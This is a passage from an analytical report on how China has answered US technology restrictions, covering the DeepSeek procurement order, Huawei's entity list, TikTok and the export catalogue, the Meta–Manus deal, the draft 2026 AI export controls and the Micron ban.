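| 27 July | US officials threaten investigations and sanctions over distillation | "All necessary measures" against any act that substantively harms China's interests |
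| 9 September | Advisory by three US security agencies on distillation | "Resolute countermeasures" if the US uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI firms |
| 20 October (Foreign Ministry) | DeepSeek order | China will "resolutely safeguard" its companies' rights |
| 20 October | DeepSeek order | "All necessary measures" against any act that substantively harms China's interests |
| 20 October | Sanctions on five companies over trade secrets | Correct the mistake, "otherwise" necessary measures in response |
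| 17 November | US rule on remote access to advanced chips | "Countermeasures" if the US persists |

The word for countermeasures, 反制, appears in the September and November statements but not in the one about DeepSeek. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also uses the word, so its absence is a small sign that the ministry was not preparing to use that law in response to the order. Officials could still use the law, since it does not require particular wording in a warning.

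No later Commerce Ministry statement on DeepSeek had turned up by early December, and reports of the ministry's briefings on 26 November and 3 December did not mention the company.

On 1 December, the ministry responded to a warning from the State Department, Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative to American companies about the risks of doing business in China. It listed American measures since the presidents' meeting in Busan, including more than 20 actions by the Federal Communications Commission, the rule on remote access to chips and the sanctions on AI start-ups. It did not raise the DeepSeek order again, even though Homeland Security was one of the three agencies behind the warning. The list was probably not meant to be complete, but the omission suggests that the order was not among the ministry's main grievances.

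### Whether such phrases predict action

No study seems to have tested whether the Commerce Ministry's stock phrases predict what it does next. The closest research deals with military and territorial disputes. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, examined Chinese warnings in past crises, including those before the wars in Korea and with India and Vietnam. It found that Beijing had tended to escalate its warnings in steps, through both the wording and the rank of the source. A spokesperson's answer to a question ranks low on such a scale. If trade officials work similarly, a serious threat over DeepSeek would probably use more specific language or come from a more senior official.

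Beijing can also have reasons to make a threat it doesn't intend to carry out. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats even when nothing followed. The scenarios were territorial and maritime disputes, which probably stir stronger feelings than American software purchasing. Still, the result suggests that a ministry might prefer "all necessary measures" to a named penalty partly because the vaguer phrase lets it look tough at home without committing itself.

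Officials use this language so often that it is little guide to what they will do. On 26 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised to "continue" taking necessary measures over a new round of American tariffs on several countries. The ministry did, however, follow a warning in June 2026 with action. It is more useful to look at whether officials identify the offending act, use the word "countermeasures" or set a deadline. By those criteria, the DeepSeek statement is one of the weaker threats in the table.

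### Beijing's case and the American answer

The ministry argues, roughly, that Washington is overstretching the idea of security. In its view, every country can protect its security but should act on evidence and treat companies alike. The ministry says China regulates data and its AI companies follow local law. It concludes that because Washington singled out a Chinese company anyway, while Chinese models were catching up with American ones, security must be an excuse for holding back a competitor.

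Chinese experts in state media also said the order would hurt the United States. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Zhang interviewed, predicted that it would substantially raise the cost of AI for agencies and contractors. He also saw it as part of a wider effort to counter Chinese open models. He said Washington is acting against distillation and developing its own open models, while procurement bans, restrictions on defence suppliers and congressional investigations make Chinese models riskier for American companies to use. This explains the order's importance more convincingly than the direct loss of federal users does, because it shows how a rule for agencies could influence companies it doesn't cover.

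Xiang Ligang, head of a technology industry alliance in Beijing, argued that earlier American restrictions on Chinese apps and hardware had failed to stop their spread and had hurt American innovation. Zhang supports this point by citing a petition from the chipmaker Intel for an exception to the American ban on foreign-made advanced robots. Intel said it had no proven domestic alternative and replacing its machines would take years. The comparison fits DeepSeek poorly because federal agencies have cheap alternatives, though switching could cost a contractor more if it has already built a product around DeepSeek.

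Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's think tank, told Global Times that the order takes away American users' freedom to choose and could push them towards riskier tools. But private users can still choose, and Zhou gave no example of a riskier product that agencies would have to adopt.

The experts' optimism about Chinese AI could also weaken the ministry's case for countermeasures. Ma said that the order might do little to slow the worldwide spread of open models, because anyone can download and run them. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had handled more than 30 percent of US companies' use of the AI gateway OpenRouter every week since 8 February 2026, and as much as 46 percent. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business, because many large companies buy directly from American developers. But if Ma is right and the order barely affects this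 demand, Beijing will find it harder to claim that the order "substantively" harms China's interests.

The United States can answer the complaint about discrimination by pointing to the order's published reasons, which concern data security rather than competition, and to its earlier use of the 2018 act against a Swiss company. The order also concerns the government's own computers, for which states normally have wide freedom to choose suppliers. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement forbids countries that have joined it to discriminate against one another's suppliers in the purchases it covers, with an exception for security. China applied to join the agreement in 2007 but had not been admitted by 2025, which weakens its complaint.

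Beijing's argument is strongest against the ban on isolated copies of DeepSeek's models on American servers, because these copies send nothing to China. The remaining risk is hidden behaviour in the models, and how seriously Washington takes it depends on how much it trusts the Chinese government, which DeepSeek answers to. A Chinese data protection law or a spokesperson's assurance that Chinese AI is safe will not resolve that concern.

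## Huawei and TikTok, 2019 to 2020: a blacklist threatened and a technology export catalogue used

Washington has restricted other Chinese technology companies much more severely than DeepSeek. In 2019 it cut Huawei off from American suppliers, and in 2020 it tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the Huawei ban by announcing a blacklist, which it left empty for more than three years. It responded to the TikTok demand by amending its catalogue of export-controlled technologies, which attracted less attention than the blacklist but achieved far more.

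### A blacklist with no names on it

The US Commerce Department added Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Officials said they would normally refuse licences to supply the company, which had spent about $11 billion with American suppliers in 2018. Within days Google began cutting Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps.

On 31 May Gao Feng, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson, announced that China would set up an unreliable entity list for foreign companies that cut off Chinese firms for non-commercial reasons. Gao named no companies and said details would follow soon.

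Officials then tried to pressure foreign companies through the threat alone. The New York Times reported that in early June they called in technology companies including Microsoft, Dell and Samsung and warned them of serious consequences if they cooperated with the American ban. China also investigated the delivery company FedEx, which had misrouted some of Huawei's parcels, and state media hinted that it could be listed. In May 2020, when Washington restricted Huawei's access to foreign-made chips as well, Global Times cited an unnamed source who said China was ready to act against Apple, Qualcomm, Cisco and Boeing. The ministry did not list any of the companies named here.

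China published the rules for the list on 19 September 2020, almost 16 months after Gao's announcement and one day after American officials said they would remove TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat from US app stores. The list still had no names on it. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Chinese officials had considered adding Cisco, a competitor of Huawei, but that some leaders wanted to wait until after the American presidential election.

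Beijing had good reasons to hesitate. Chinese phone makers built their best models around Qualcomm's chips, Intel supplied most of the country's servers, and Apple's contractors employed huge numbers of Chinese factory workers. Banning any of these companies from trade would have hurt Chinese firms quickly. The American chipmakers were also poor targets because US law had forced them to stop selling to Huawei, and they were lobbying Washington for licences to resume. A ban on Apple or Boeing could also have wrecked the trade deal that the two governments spent most of 2019 negotiating and signed in January 2020.

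The ministry finally used the list on 16 February 2023, against two American arms makers, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense. It barred them from trading with China or making new investments there, banned their senior executives from entering the country, and fined each company twice the value of its arms sales to Taiwan since September 2020. There has been no public sign that either company paid. The ministry cited the arms sales, though the announcement came 12 days after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

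Neither company depended much on Chinese customers. The ministry also listed only Raytheon's missile business, so the group's Pratt & Whitney and Collins Aerospace divisions could still supply engines and parts for Chinese airliners. Beijing had announced the list to protect Huawei's supplies, but first used it to punish companies for selling weapons to Taiwan, which did China almost no harm. The ministry added no large commercial companies until February 2025, when it listed the gene-sequencing company Illumina and PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein. Officials opened investigations into Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm instead of listing them.

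Even with no companies on it, the list gave foreign companies a reason not to go further than American law required, and it may have led a few to lobby harder for Huawei. But it did not stop suppliers from obeying the ban or Washington from tightening it in 2020.

### How a catalogue gave Beijing a say over TikTok

President Trump signed an order on 6 August 2020 that would ban dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, after 45 days. A second order, on 14 August, gave ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were among the companies that wanted to buy it.

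On 28 August the Commerce Ministry amended its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies for the first time since 2008. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* quotes two new entries on the restricted list, one for AI "interactive interface" technology and one for "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". The second is a fair description of the software that chooses what a TikTok user sees next.

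The catalogue did not mention ByteDance, but Chinese state media immediately made the connection. Xinhua cited Cui Fan, a trade expert and professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, who said the new restrictions could cover the company's technology, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Cui also advised ByteDance to consider suspending its sale talks. ByteDance promised to comply with the rules.

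This amounted to a veto because China's regulations require the owner of a restricted technology to get government approval twice before exporting it. The owner must first apply to the ministry before beginning substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and officials have 30 working days to decide whether to issue a letter of intent. The company needs that letter to negotiate and sign a contract, and must then apply for an export licence. Beijing can stop a sale at either stage, or discourage one by letting the company know that an application would fail.

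A buyer could have taken over TikTok's American users, brand and staff without this licence, but the recommendation system required it because ByteDance's engineers in China had developed the system and the company used related technology in its Chinese apps. The system predicts which videos will hold a person's attention from what that person has watched, skipped and shared before. Without it, a buyer would have had to build a replacement while users left for competitors.

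In September 2020 ByteDance turned down Microsoft and proposed a partnership with Oracle and Walmart, which would together have owned up to 20 percent of a new company. ByteDance said the plan would not transfer any algorithms. Trump approved it in principle, but the companies never completed it. American judges blocked the ban meant to force ByteDance to sell, and President Biden revoked Trump's first order in June 2021. The courts and the election probably did more to stop a sale in 2020 than the catalogue, though the catalogue had already changed what ByteDance was willing to offer.

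Beijing used the export catalogue more openly when American pressure returned. On 23 March 2023, the day TikTok's chief executive testified in Congress, the Commerce Ministry said that China would firmly oppose a sale, which would involve exporting technology and need the Chinese government's approval. Congress passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok or see it banned. ByteDance told an American court that the Chinese government would not allow it to sell the recommendation system. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his officials looked for a deal.

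The parties nearly had a deal on TikTok in April 2025. Then Trump announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods, and ByteDance's representatives told the White House that Beijing would no longer approve the plan until the two governments had discussed trade. China's commerce ministry could delay the plan by withholding its consent, without rejecting an application or publishing a countermeasure.

The governments agreed on a framework in Madrid that September. A Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property, so ByteDance could let an American company use the technology without selling it. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, almost five and a half years after the catalogue change. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 percent of a new joint venture that runs TikTok's American service. Other new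 investors took 5 percent, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took 30.1 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law would still have treated the app as Chinese-controlled.

ByteDance also kept ownership of the algorithm. The joint venture has a licence to use it, retrains it on American users' data and runs it in Oracle's data centres. ByteDance's businesses still handle advertising and online shopping on the American app. Critics in Congress doubted that this arrangement satisfied the 2024 law, which bars TikTok, once sold, from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. But Trump had already declared that the deal complied.

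Washington had demanded a complete sale but accepted a licence, in large part because China's Commerce Ministry could refuse to approve the export. The ministry had gained that power by adding one line to the technology export catalogue. Beijing still did not get everything it wanted, since ByteDance lost control of most of its American business.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

A weakness in the catalogue became obvious in late 2025. The catalogue controls technology that moves from China to another country, so a start-up could move its people and code abroad and then look for a foreign buyer.

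Manus appeared to have done this. The company makes an AI agent that can browse websites, write reports and do other tasks with little supervision. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched the agent in March 2025. That summer it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). One motive was to avoid American rules. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let the company get around US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms, after the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round.

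Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the foreign investment screening office at the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase on national security grounds and told the parties to reverse it, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

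Meta still complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete content some users had created on its service since the purchase. By September the founders were back in charge, but the company's future ownership was unsettled. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had been mentioned as a possible largest shareholder (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal*, 2026).

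Meta's advertising revenue from China may partly explain how Beijing could undo the American company's completed purchase of Manus, a Singaporean company. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but advertisers based in China brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, far more than it paid for Manus. Manus's founders also had strong personal reasons to stay on good terms with the Chinese authorities.

The Manus decision does not look like retaliation. Officials did not tie it to any American measure, and the deal itself gave them a motive, since an American competitor was about to acquire Chinese-built AI and the people who made it. But the decision harmed a large American technology company more than the unreliable entity list had harmed any such company in the list's first five years. Even the state-run China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026)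 described the outcome as a "rare unwinding" of a prominent cross-border deal.

荣 argues that the case pushed officials towards clearer rules. The State Council's outbound investment regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026, deal mainly with how companies and their shareholders move abroad. The technology catalogue could then specify which AI technologies they are barred from taking with them.

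### The AI catalogue of October 2026

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent about a month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The limits might have covered both open-weight and closed models, as well as unreleased models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that officials also wanted to keep promising start-ups from coming under Western control, a concern that fits the Manus case.

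The proposal the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October was milder than those reports had suggested. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

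The AI bans are narrow and cover products that few companies would expect to sell abroad even without a ban. They apply to software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code; models trained on "core data", which is Chinese law's category for the state's most sensitive information; and high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

The licence requirement matters more to ordinary AI companies. As 荣 describes the draft, it applies to the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. A model trained on "important data", a category less sensitive than core data, also needs a licence. For agents, one of several tests is whether the system can coordinate at least 60 agents at once without taking more than twice as long as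 a single agent. The draft also restricts designs for advanced chips and the technology for linking 10,000 or more AI processors, though Chinese companies could still sell finished chips.

In January 2025 the Biden administration had used the same threshold in a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May, before most of it took effect. The precedent supports the Chinese ministry's claim that it followed international practice. The top-ten test is harder to apply, because a developer could start or stop meeting it when a competitor releases a new model.

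A company's obligations depend on how the model reaches foreign users. The table combines the bans in the draft with the ministry's explanation, as Xinhua reported it on 16 October.

| How a Chinese model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, website, subscription software or a paid connection for programmers | Outside the controls |
| In a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
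| Through weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Through a new open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence or similar |
| On the Chinese company's own servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| On a foreign customer's servers, if the technology is restricted | Ordinary licence |
| In any form that exports the core technology of a model trained on core data | Banned |

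Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use a closed Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters. It can send questions to the developer's servers in China without a Chinese export licence. If it wants a copy on its own machines so that customer data stays in Indonesia, the developer has to apply for a licence. The draft is therefore most lenient towards the kind of access that most worries American officials, in which users' data goes to the Chinese company.

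DeepSeek's existing models would be exempt from the export controls. 荣 notes that V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but ranks among the world's top ten. The exemption for public technology covers it because DeepSeek has published the full weights. The status of future models is less certain. Releasing new restricted technology as open source would count as an export that gets an automatic licence, and the ministry says approval would be almost immediate. But companies would have to apply for the licence, so officials would learn of a release in advance and have a procedure they could later make stricter.

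### The duty to register, and where the draft stands

One part of the package took effect at once, requiring companies from 16 October to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. The ministries' announcement applies this rule to selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must give the names of both parties, the destination, the intended use and the expected price, and they judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

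If Manus's technology had still belonged to a company in China, the ministry would have learned of a deal like Meta's in advance under the rule on changes of control. However, registration is not a licence, and export control does not usually mean a ban, as the consultant Leonhard Xu points out in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

DeepSeek was among the first to complete the process. On 22 October, two days after the Commerce Ministry protested against the American order, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI developer, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing (第一财经, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). MiniMax's registration covers some models that it has not yet released (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). To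 reassure foreign customers, the account said that companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

The public had until 15 November to comment. No final catalogue had appeared by early December, so the registration duty still applied. Earlier revisions suggest that the duty could last well into 2027. The ministry took about a year to finish a revision proposed in December 2022, and about six months to finish one on battery technology proposed in January 2025. Drafts can also loosen restrictions. The 2022 proposal would have limited the 2020 entry on AI interfaces to technology for Chinese and minority languages, according to Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs* (2022).

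The July talks and the Manus case explain the draft's AI controls better than the American order on DeepSeek does. The controls appeared three days before the order became public. Chinese officials may have heard about it earlier from DeepSeek, but a dispute over government software would not explain why the draft also covers solar cells and gene therapy. The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country.

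The catalogue still matters to the dispute with Washington. 荣 writes that the controls also give China bargaining chips in international talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator cited by China Money Network, warned that the United States might respond to them with restrictions of its own. Cui Fan, who advised ByteDance in 2020, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps to stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

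The catalogue would be awkward to use over DeepSeek, though. Washington wanted an American company to buy TikTok's technology, and Beijing could block the sale. In the DeepSeek order, Washington is rejecting the technology, so withholding it from federal agencies would only help enforce the ban. The ministry could restrict new open-source releases to hurt American start-ups that build on Chinese models, but that would also drive away the foreign users DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors have worked to win.

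## Micron, 2023: a security review that ended in a purchase ban

China has also kept American technology out of sensitive systems. On 21 May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. Of Beijing's past measures against American companies, this one most resembles the DeepSeek order.

### From the chip controls to the ban

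On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips, including memory chips. In December it added Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading producer of flash memory, to the Entity List. That month Congress also passed a law that, starting in December 2027, will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from YMTC or ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker. Micron competes with both companies.

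Beijing's first formal response was a complaint to the World Trade Organization. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced its review of Micron on the evening of 31 March 2023, almost six months after the October controls and on the day Japan announced its own limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. The notice, which DigiChina (2023) translated, cited the need to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure but did not name a product, a complaint or an incident. The regulator's review office had never investigated a foreign company before, according to Deng. Micron said it was "cooperating fully" and stood by the security of its products, The Edge Markets reported.

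The regulator announced its finding 51 days later. It said Micron's products had "serious network security risks" that threatened the infrastructure supply chain and national security, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Operators of critical infrastructure therefore had to stop buying the company's products.

The ban applied only to new purchases by these operators. They did not have to remove existing Micron chips, and the company could still sell to makers of phones, cars and home computers. But China defines critical infrastructure broadly, including telecoms, transport and finance, and officials notify operators individually instead of publishing a list, so Micron could not look up which of its customers the ban covered.

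### How a cybersecurity review works

*Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) sets out the full rules. A state-owned bank that wants to buy a storage system from an American company, for example, has to judge for itself whether the purchase could affect national security. If it could, the bank sends the review office a risk analysis and the draft contract. The bank must also get the supplier to promise not to take users' data, control the equipment illegally or cut off supplies "without reasonable grounds". An American supplier can't offer much reassurance about supplies, because Washington could order it to stop supplying.

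The office has 10 working days to decide whether to hold a review and another 30 to reach a preliminary conclusion, or 45 in a complicated case. It then consults the other agencies in the system, including the Commerce Ministry, the central bank and the Ministry of State Security. They have 15 working days to reply. If they disagree, a special procedure begins that normally takes up to 90 working days. The Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, must approve the outcome.

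Under this procedure, officials are supposed to examine each purchase separately. As DigiChina points out, they might allow a piece of equipment in a slightly sensitive factory but not in a core part of the electricity grid. The Micron review covered everything the company sold in China, which suggests that it did not begin with a single operator's application.

Officials most likely started the review on their own initiative, according to DigiChina. Article 16 explicitly provides for this, though DigiChina wrote that the rules did not. The article allows a review of any product that a member agency considers a possible threat to national security, as long as the Central Commission approves. If officials used this article, the party leadership agreed to the Micron case before it was announced. The review took seven weeks, which is within the ordinary timetable and suggests that the agencies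 disagreed little.

The regulator had already stretched its powers in 2021, when it opened a review of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The rules at the time did not clearly cover foreign listings, so officials rewrote them afterwards. They fined Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022.

A supplier under review must hand over any extra material the office requests. It can complain that the reviewers are biased or have leaked its secrets, but the complaint goes to the review office itself or to another "relevant department". The measures do not entitle a supplier to see the evidence, comment on a draft finding or appeal.

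### The missing evidence and the case for retaliation

The Cyberspace Administration did not say what risks it had found or in which products, as the South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases* noted. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

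Memory products can have security flaws. A solid-state drive, for example, contains a small processor whose software an attacker could alter. A plain DRAM chip is much less useful to a spy because it has no connection of its own to the outside world. Nobody outside the review can judge how serious the danger was without knowing which products the regulator had in mind.

The argument about supply, which reviewers also have to consider, was better. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing whom DigiChina cites, pointed to Washington's frequent changes to its export rules. A Chinese telecoms carrier that relied on Micron could lose its supplier with little warning. The American controls could therefore have given Beijing both a motive to retaliate and a legitimate reason to act under its own rules. But switching to the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix would only partly solve the problem,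 since both depended on American equipment and Washington could pressure them too.

Many analysts saw the ban as retaliation, partly because of its timing. The regulator published its finding on the last day of a G7 summit in Hiroshima, where the leaders of seven rich democracies had criticised economic coercion. The economist Gary Ng said the summit's strong statement might have made tensions worse, according to DW (2023).

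Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese buyers could replace its chips with South Korean ones. Restrictions on Intel or Qualcomm would have hurt factories in China that use those companies' chips in phones and other goods for export. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore quoted by DW, thought Beijing was showing that it would accept some pain but would take care to limit it. A law firm writing on Mondaq also concluded that China was unlikely to target American chipmakers with larger market shares and fewer substitutes.

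Chinese media singled out Micron, accusing it of lobbying for the American controls, a claim that DigiChina reported but did not check. Micron had accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese DRAM maker, of stealing its trade secrets, and Washington then cut that company off from American equipment in 2018.

Beijing did not present the ban as retaliation. Xu's (2023) *US Chipmaker Micron Fails China Cybersecurity Review* reported that the regulator described the review as a way to protect infrastructure and said foreign companies were still welcome if they obeyed Chinese law. Experts quoted in Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* called it an individual case that did not target any country. That is possible, but retaliation is the more convincing explanation because Beijing chose a replaceable American company six months into a dispute over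 chips and published no evidence.

The ban failed to pressure Washington into relaxing its chip controls. DW reported that even before the review's finding, the White House had asked South Korean chipmakers not to fill any gap Micron left. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023.

### What the ban cost Micron

The day after the finding, Micron's finance chief estimated that the company could lose a low to high single-digit percentage of its revenue. Within four weeks the estimate had grown. According to Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023), half of its sales to Chinese and Hong Kong companies were now at risk, and those companies accounted for about a quarter of its total sales, including those through distributors. The Lewiston Tribune (2023) put the amount at risk at one-eighth of revenue, which would be about $1.9 billion a year at 2023 sales levels.

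The filing also shows that the ban's effects were spreading beyond its formal limits. Infrastructure operators and government representatives were contacting Micron's customers, including phone makers, about their future use of Micron's chips. A phone maker that sold to a state telecoms carrier had good reason to switch suppliers even if it could still buy from Micron.

On the day of that filing, 16 June 2023, Micron announced that it would invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its chip-packaging plant in Xi'an. In November China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, told Micron's chief executive that China welcomed more such investment. Beijing evidently wanted the company's factory and jobs while it kept its chips out of important networks.

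The damage is hard to measure because memory prices rise and fall sharply. Micron's total revenue fell by 49 percent in fiscal 2023, mostly because of a worldwide slump that had begun well before the ban. Sales in mainland China rose the following year as prices recovered. The table's figures come from Stock Analysis' *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU)*, Chinascope, Micron's accounts for 2022 and, for the latest year, Duprey's *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue* (2026). They exclude Hong Kong, so they are not comparable with the "quarter" in Micron's filing.

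| Micron's fiscal year, ending around 31 August | Revenue from mainland China | Share of total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $3.31 billion | 10.8% |
| 2023 (ban in May) | $2.18 billion | 14.0% |
| 2024 | $3.05 billion | 12.1% |
| 2025 | $2.64 billion | 7.1% |
| 2026 | $8.34 billion | 6.3% |

China's share of Micron's revenue halved between 2023 and 2025, but the ban caused only part of this decline. American technology companies were buying enormous amounts of memory for AI, which would have reduced China's share even without the ban. From December 2024, US rules also restricted sales to China of the specialised memory that AI chips need. In 2026 the AI boom more than tripled Micron's revenue from mainland China despite the ban.

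The loss is clearer in the part of the business that the ban targeted. In September 2023 Micron said in its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) that the decision had hurt it "particularly in the domestic data center and networking markets". Two years later these sales had not recovered, and Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025). It would continue to serve Chinese car and phone companies. It would also keep two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, including the computer maker Lenovo, according to TechInformed's *Micron to exit from China server chips market*.

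Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain from Micron's retreat, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Exits China Server Chips* (2025). The ban thus reduced the competition YMTC and CXMT faced at home while American controls made it harder for them to buy equipment. CXMT raised $8.6 billion in a share sale in July 2026 and plans to launch a new server memory product by the end of the year, according to *Micron Stock Dips 4% On Chinese Competitor's Breakthrough* (2026). CXMT's technology is still two to three generations behind the market leaders'.

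The trade truce of autumn 2025 did not end the ban. The truce covered only later countermeasures, and Beijing had never called the ban a countermeasure. Micron still listed the ban as a risk to its business in its quarterly report of March 2026.

### From a published ban to private instructions

Chinese officials have since discouraged purchases of other American products, usually without a formal review. Some of these efforts are public, such as the purchasing standards for government computers that the Finance Ministry and the industry ministry published in December 2023. The standards tell agencies to look for "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. On the same day, a state testing centre published a list of approved products that included chips from Huawei and Phytium, another Chinese designer, but none from the American companies Intel and AMD. The list also left out Microsoft's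 Windows. The standards do not ban any foreign company by name, but they make it much harder for an agency to buy from one.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration also announced that it had summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking technology in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely.

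The evidence of what officials then told Chinese buyers comes mainly from press reports with unnamed sources. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. A Chinese industry group had also accused Intel of selling insecure products, but by then neither Intel nor Nvidia had faced formal action on security grounds, according to the Reuters story on Micron's exit, republished by Air Freight News. Nvidia did face an antitrust case.

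Retaliation does not fully explain this pressure, which came after the United States had eased its own restrictions. Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 but agreed to allow them again in July, about two weeks before the regulator summoned Nvidia. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic AI chips, and would have had that reason to discourage H20 purchases even without a dispute.

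Reuters reported the most far-reaching restriction in November 2025, days after the trade truce. Its sources said new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on those further along. If the report is right, this went further than the Micron ban, which did not require anyone to remove products already installed.

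Officials never publish such instructions, so they can easily change them. In January 2026, after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told the chip was not permitted. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s for large Chinese technology companies.

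Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had also told companies in China that month to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Broadcom's VMware. Officials reportedly feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Homeland Security has much the same concern about DeepSeek's app. It was unclear how many companies had received the instruction, and several suppliers said they did little or no business in China.

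### Micron and DeepSeek compared

The Micron ban is a better comparison for the DeepSeek order than these private instructions are, because in both cases a government announced a decision against a named foreign company under an existing law.

| | Micron ban, May 2023 | DeepSeek order, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Cybersecurity Review Measures, under China's cybersecurity and national security laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
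| Published evidence | A general finding of "serious" risks | A list of risks, with references to public reports |
| Who must comply | Operators of critical infrastructure, including companies | Federal civilian agencies, and contractors in their federal work |
| What they must do | Stop buying | Stop buying and remove existing products |
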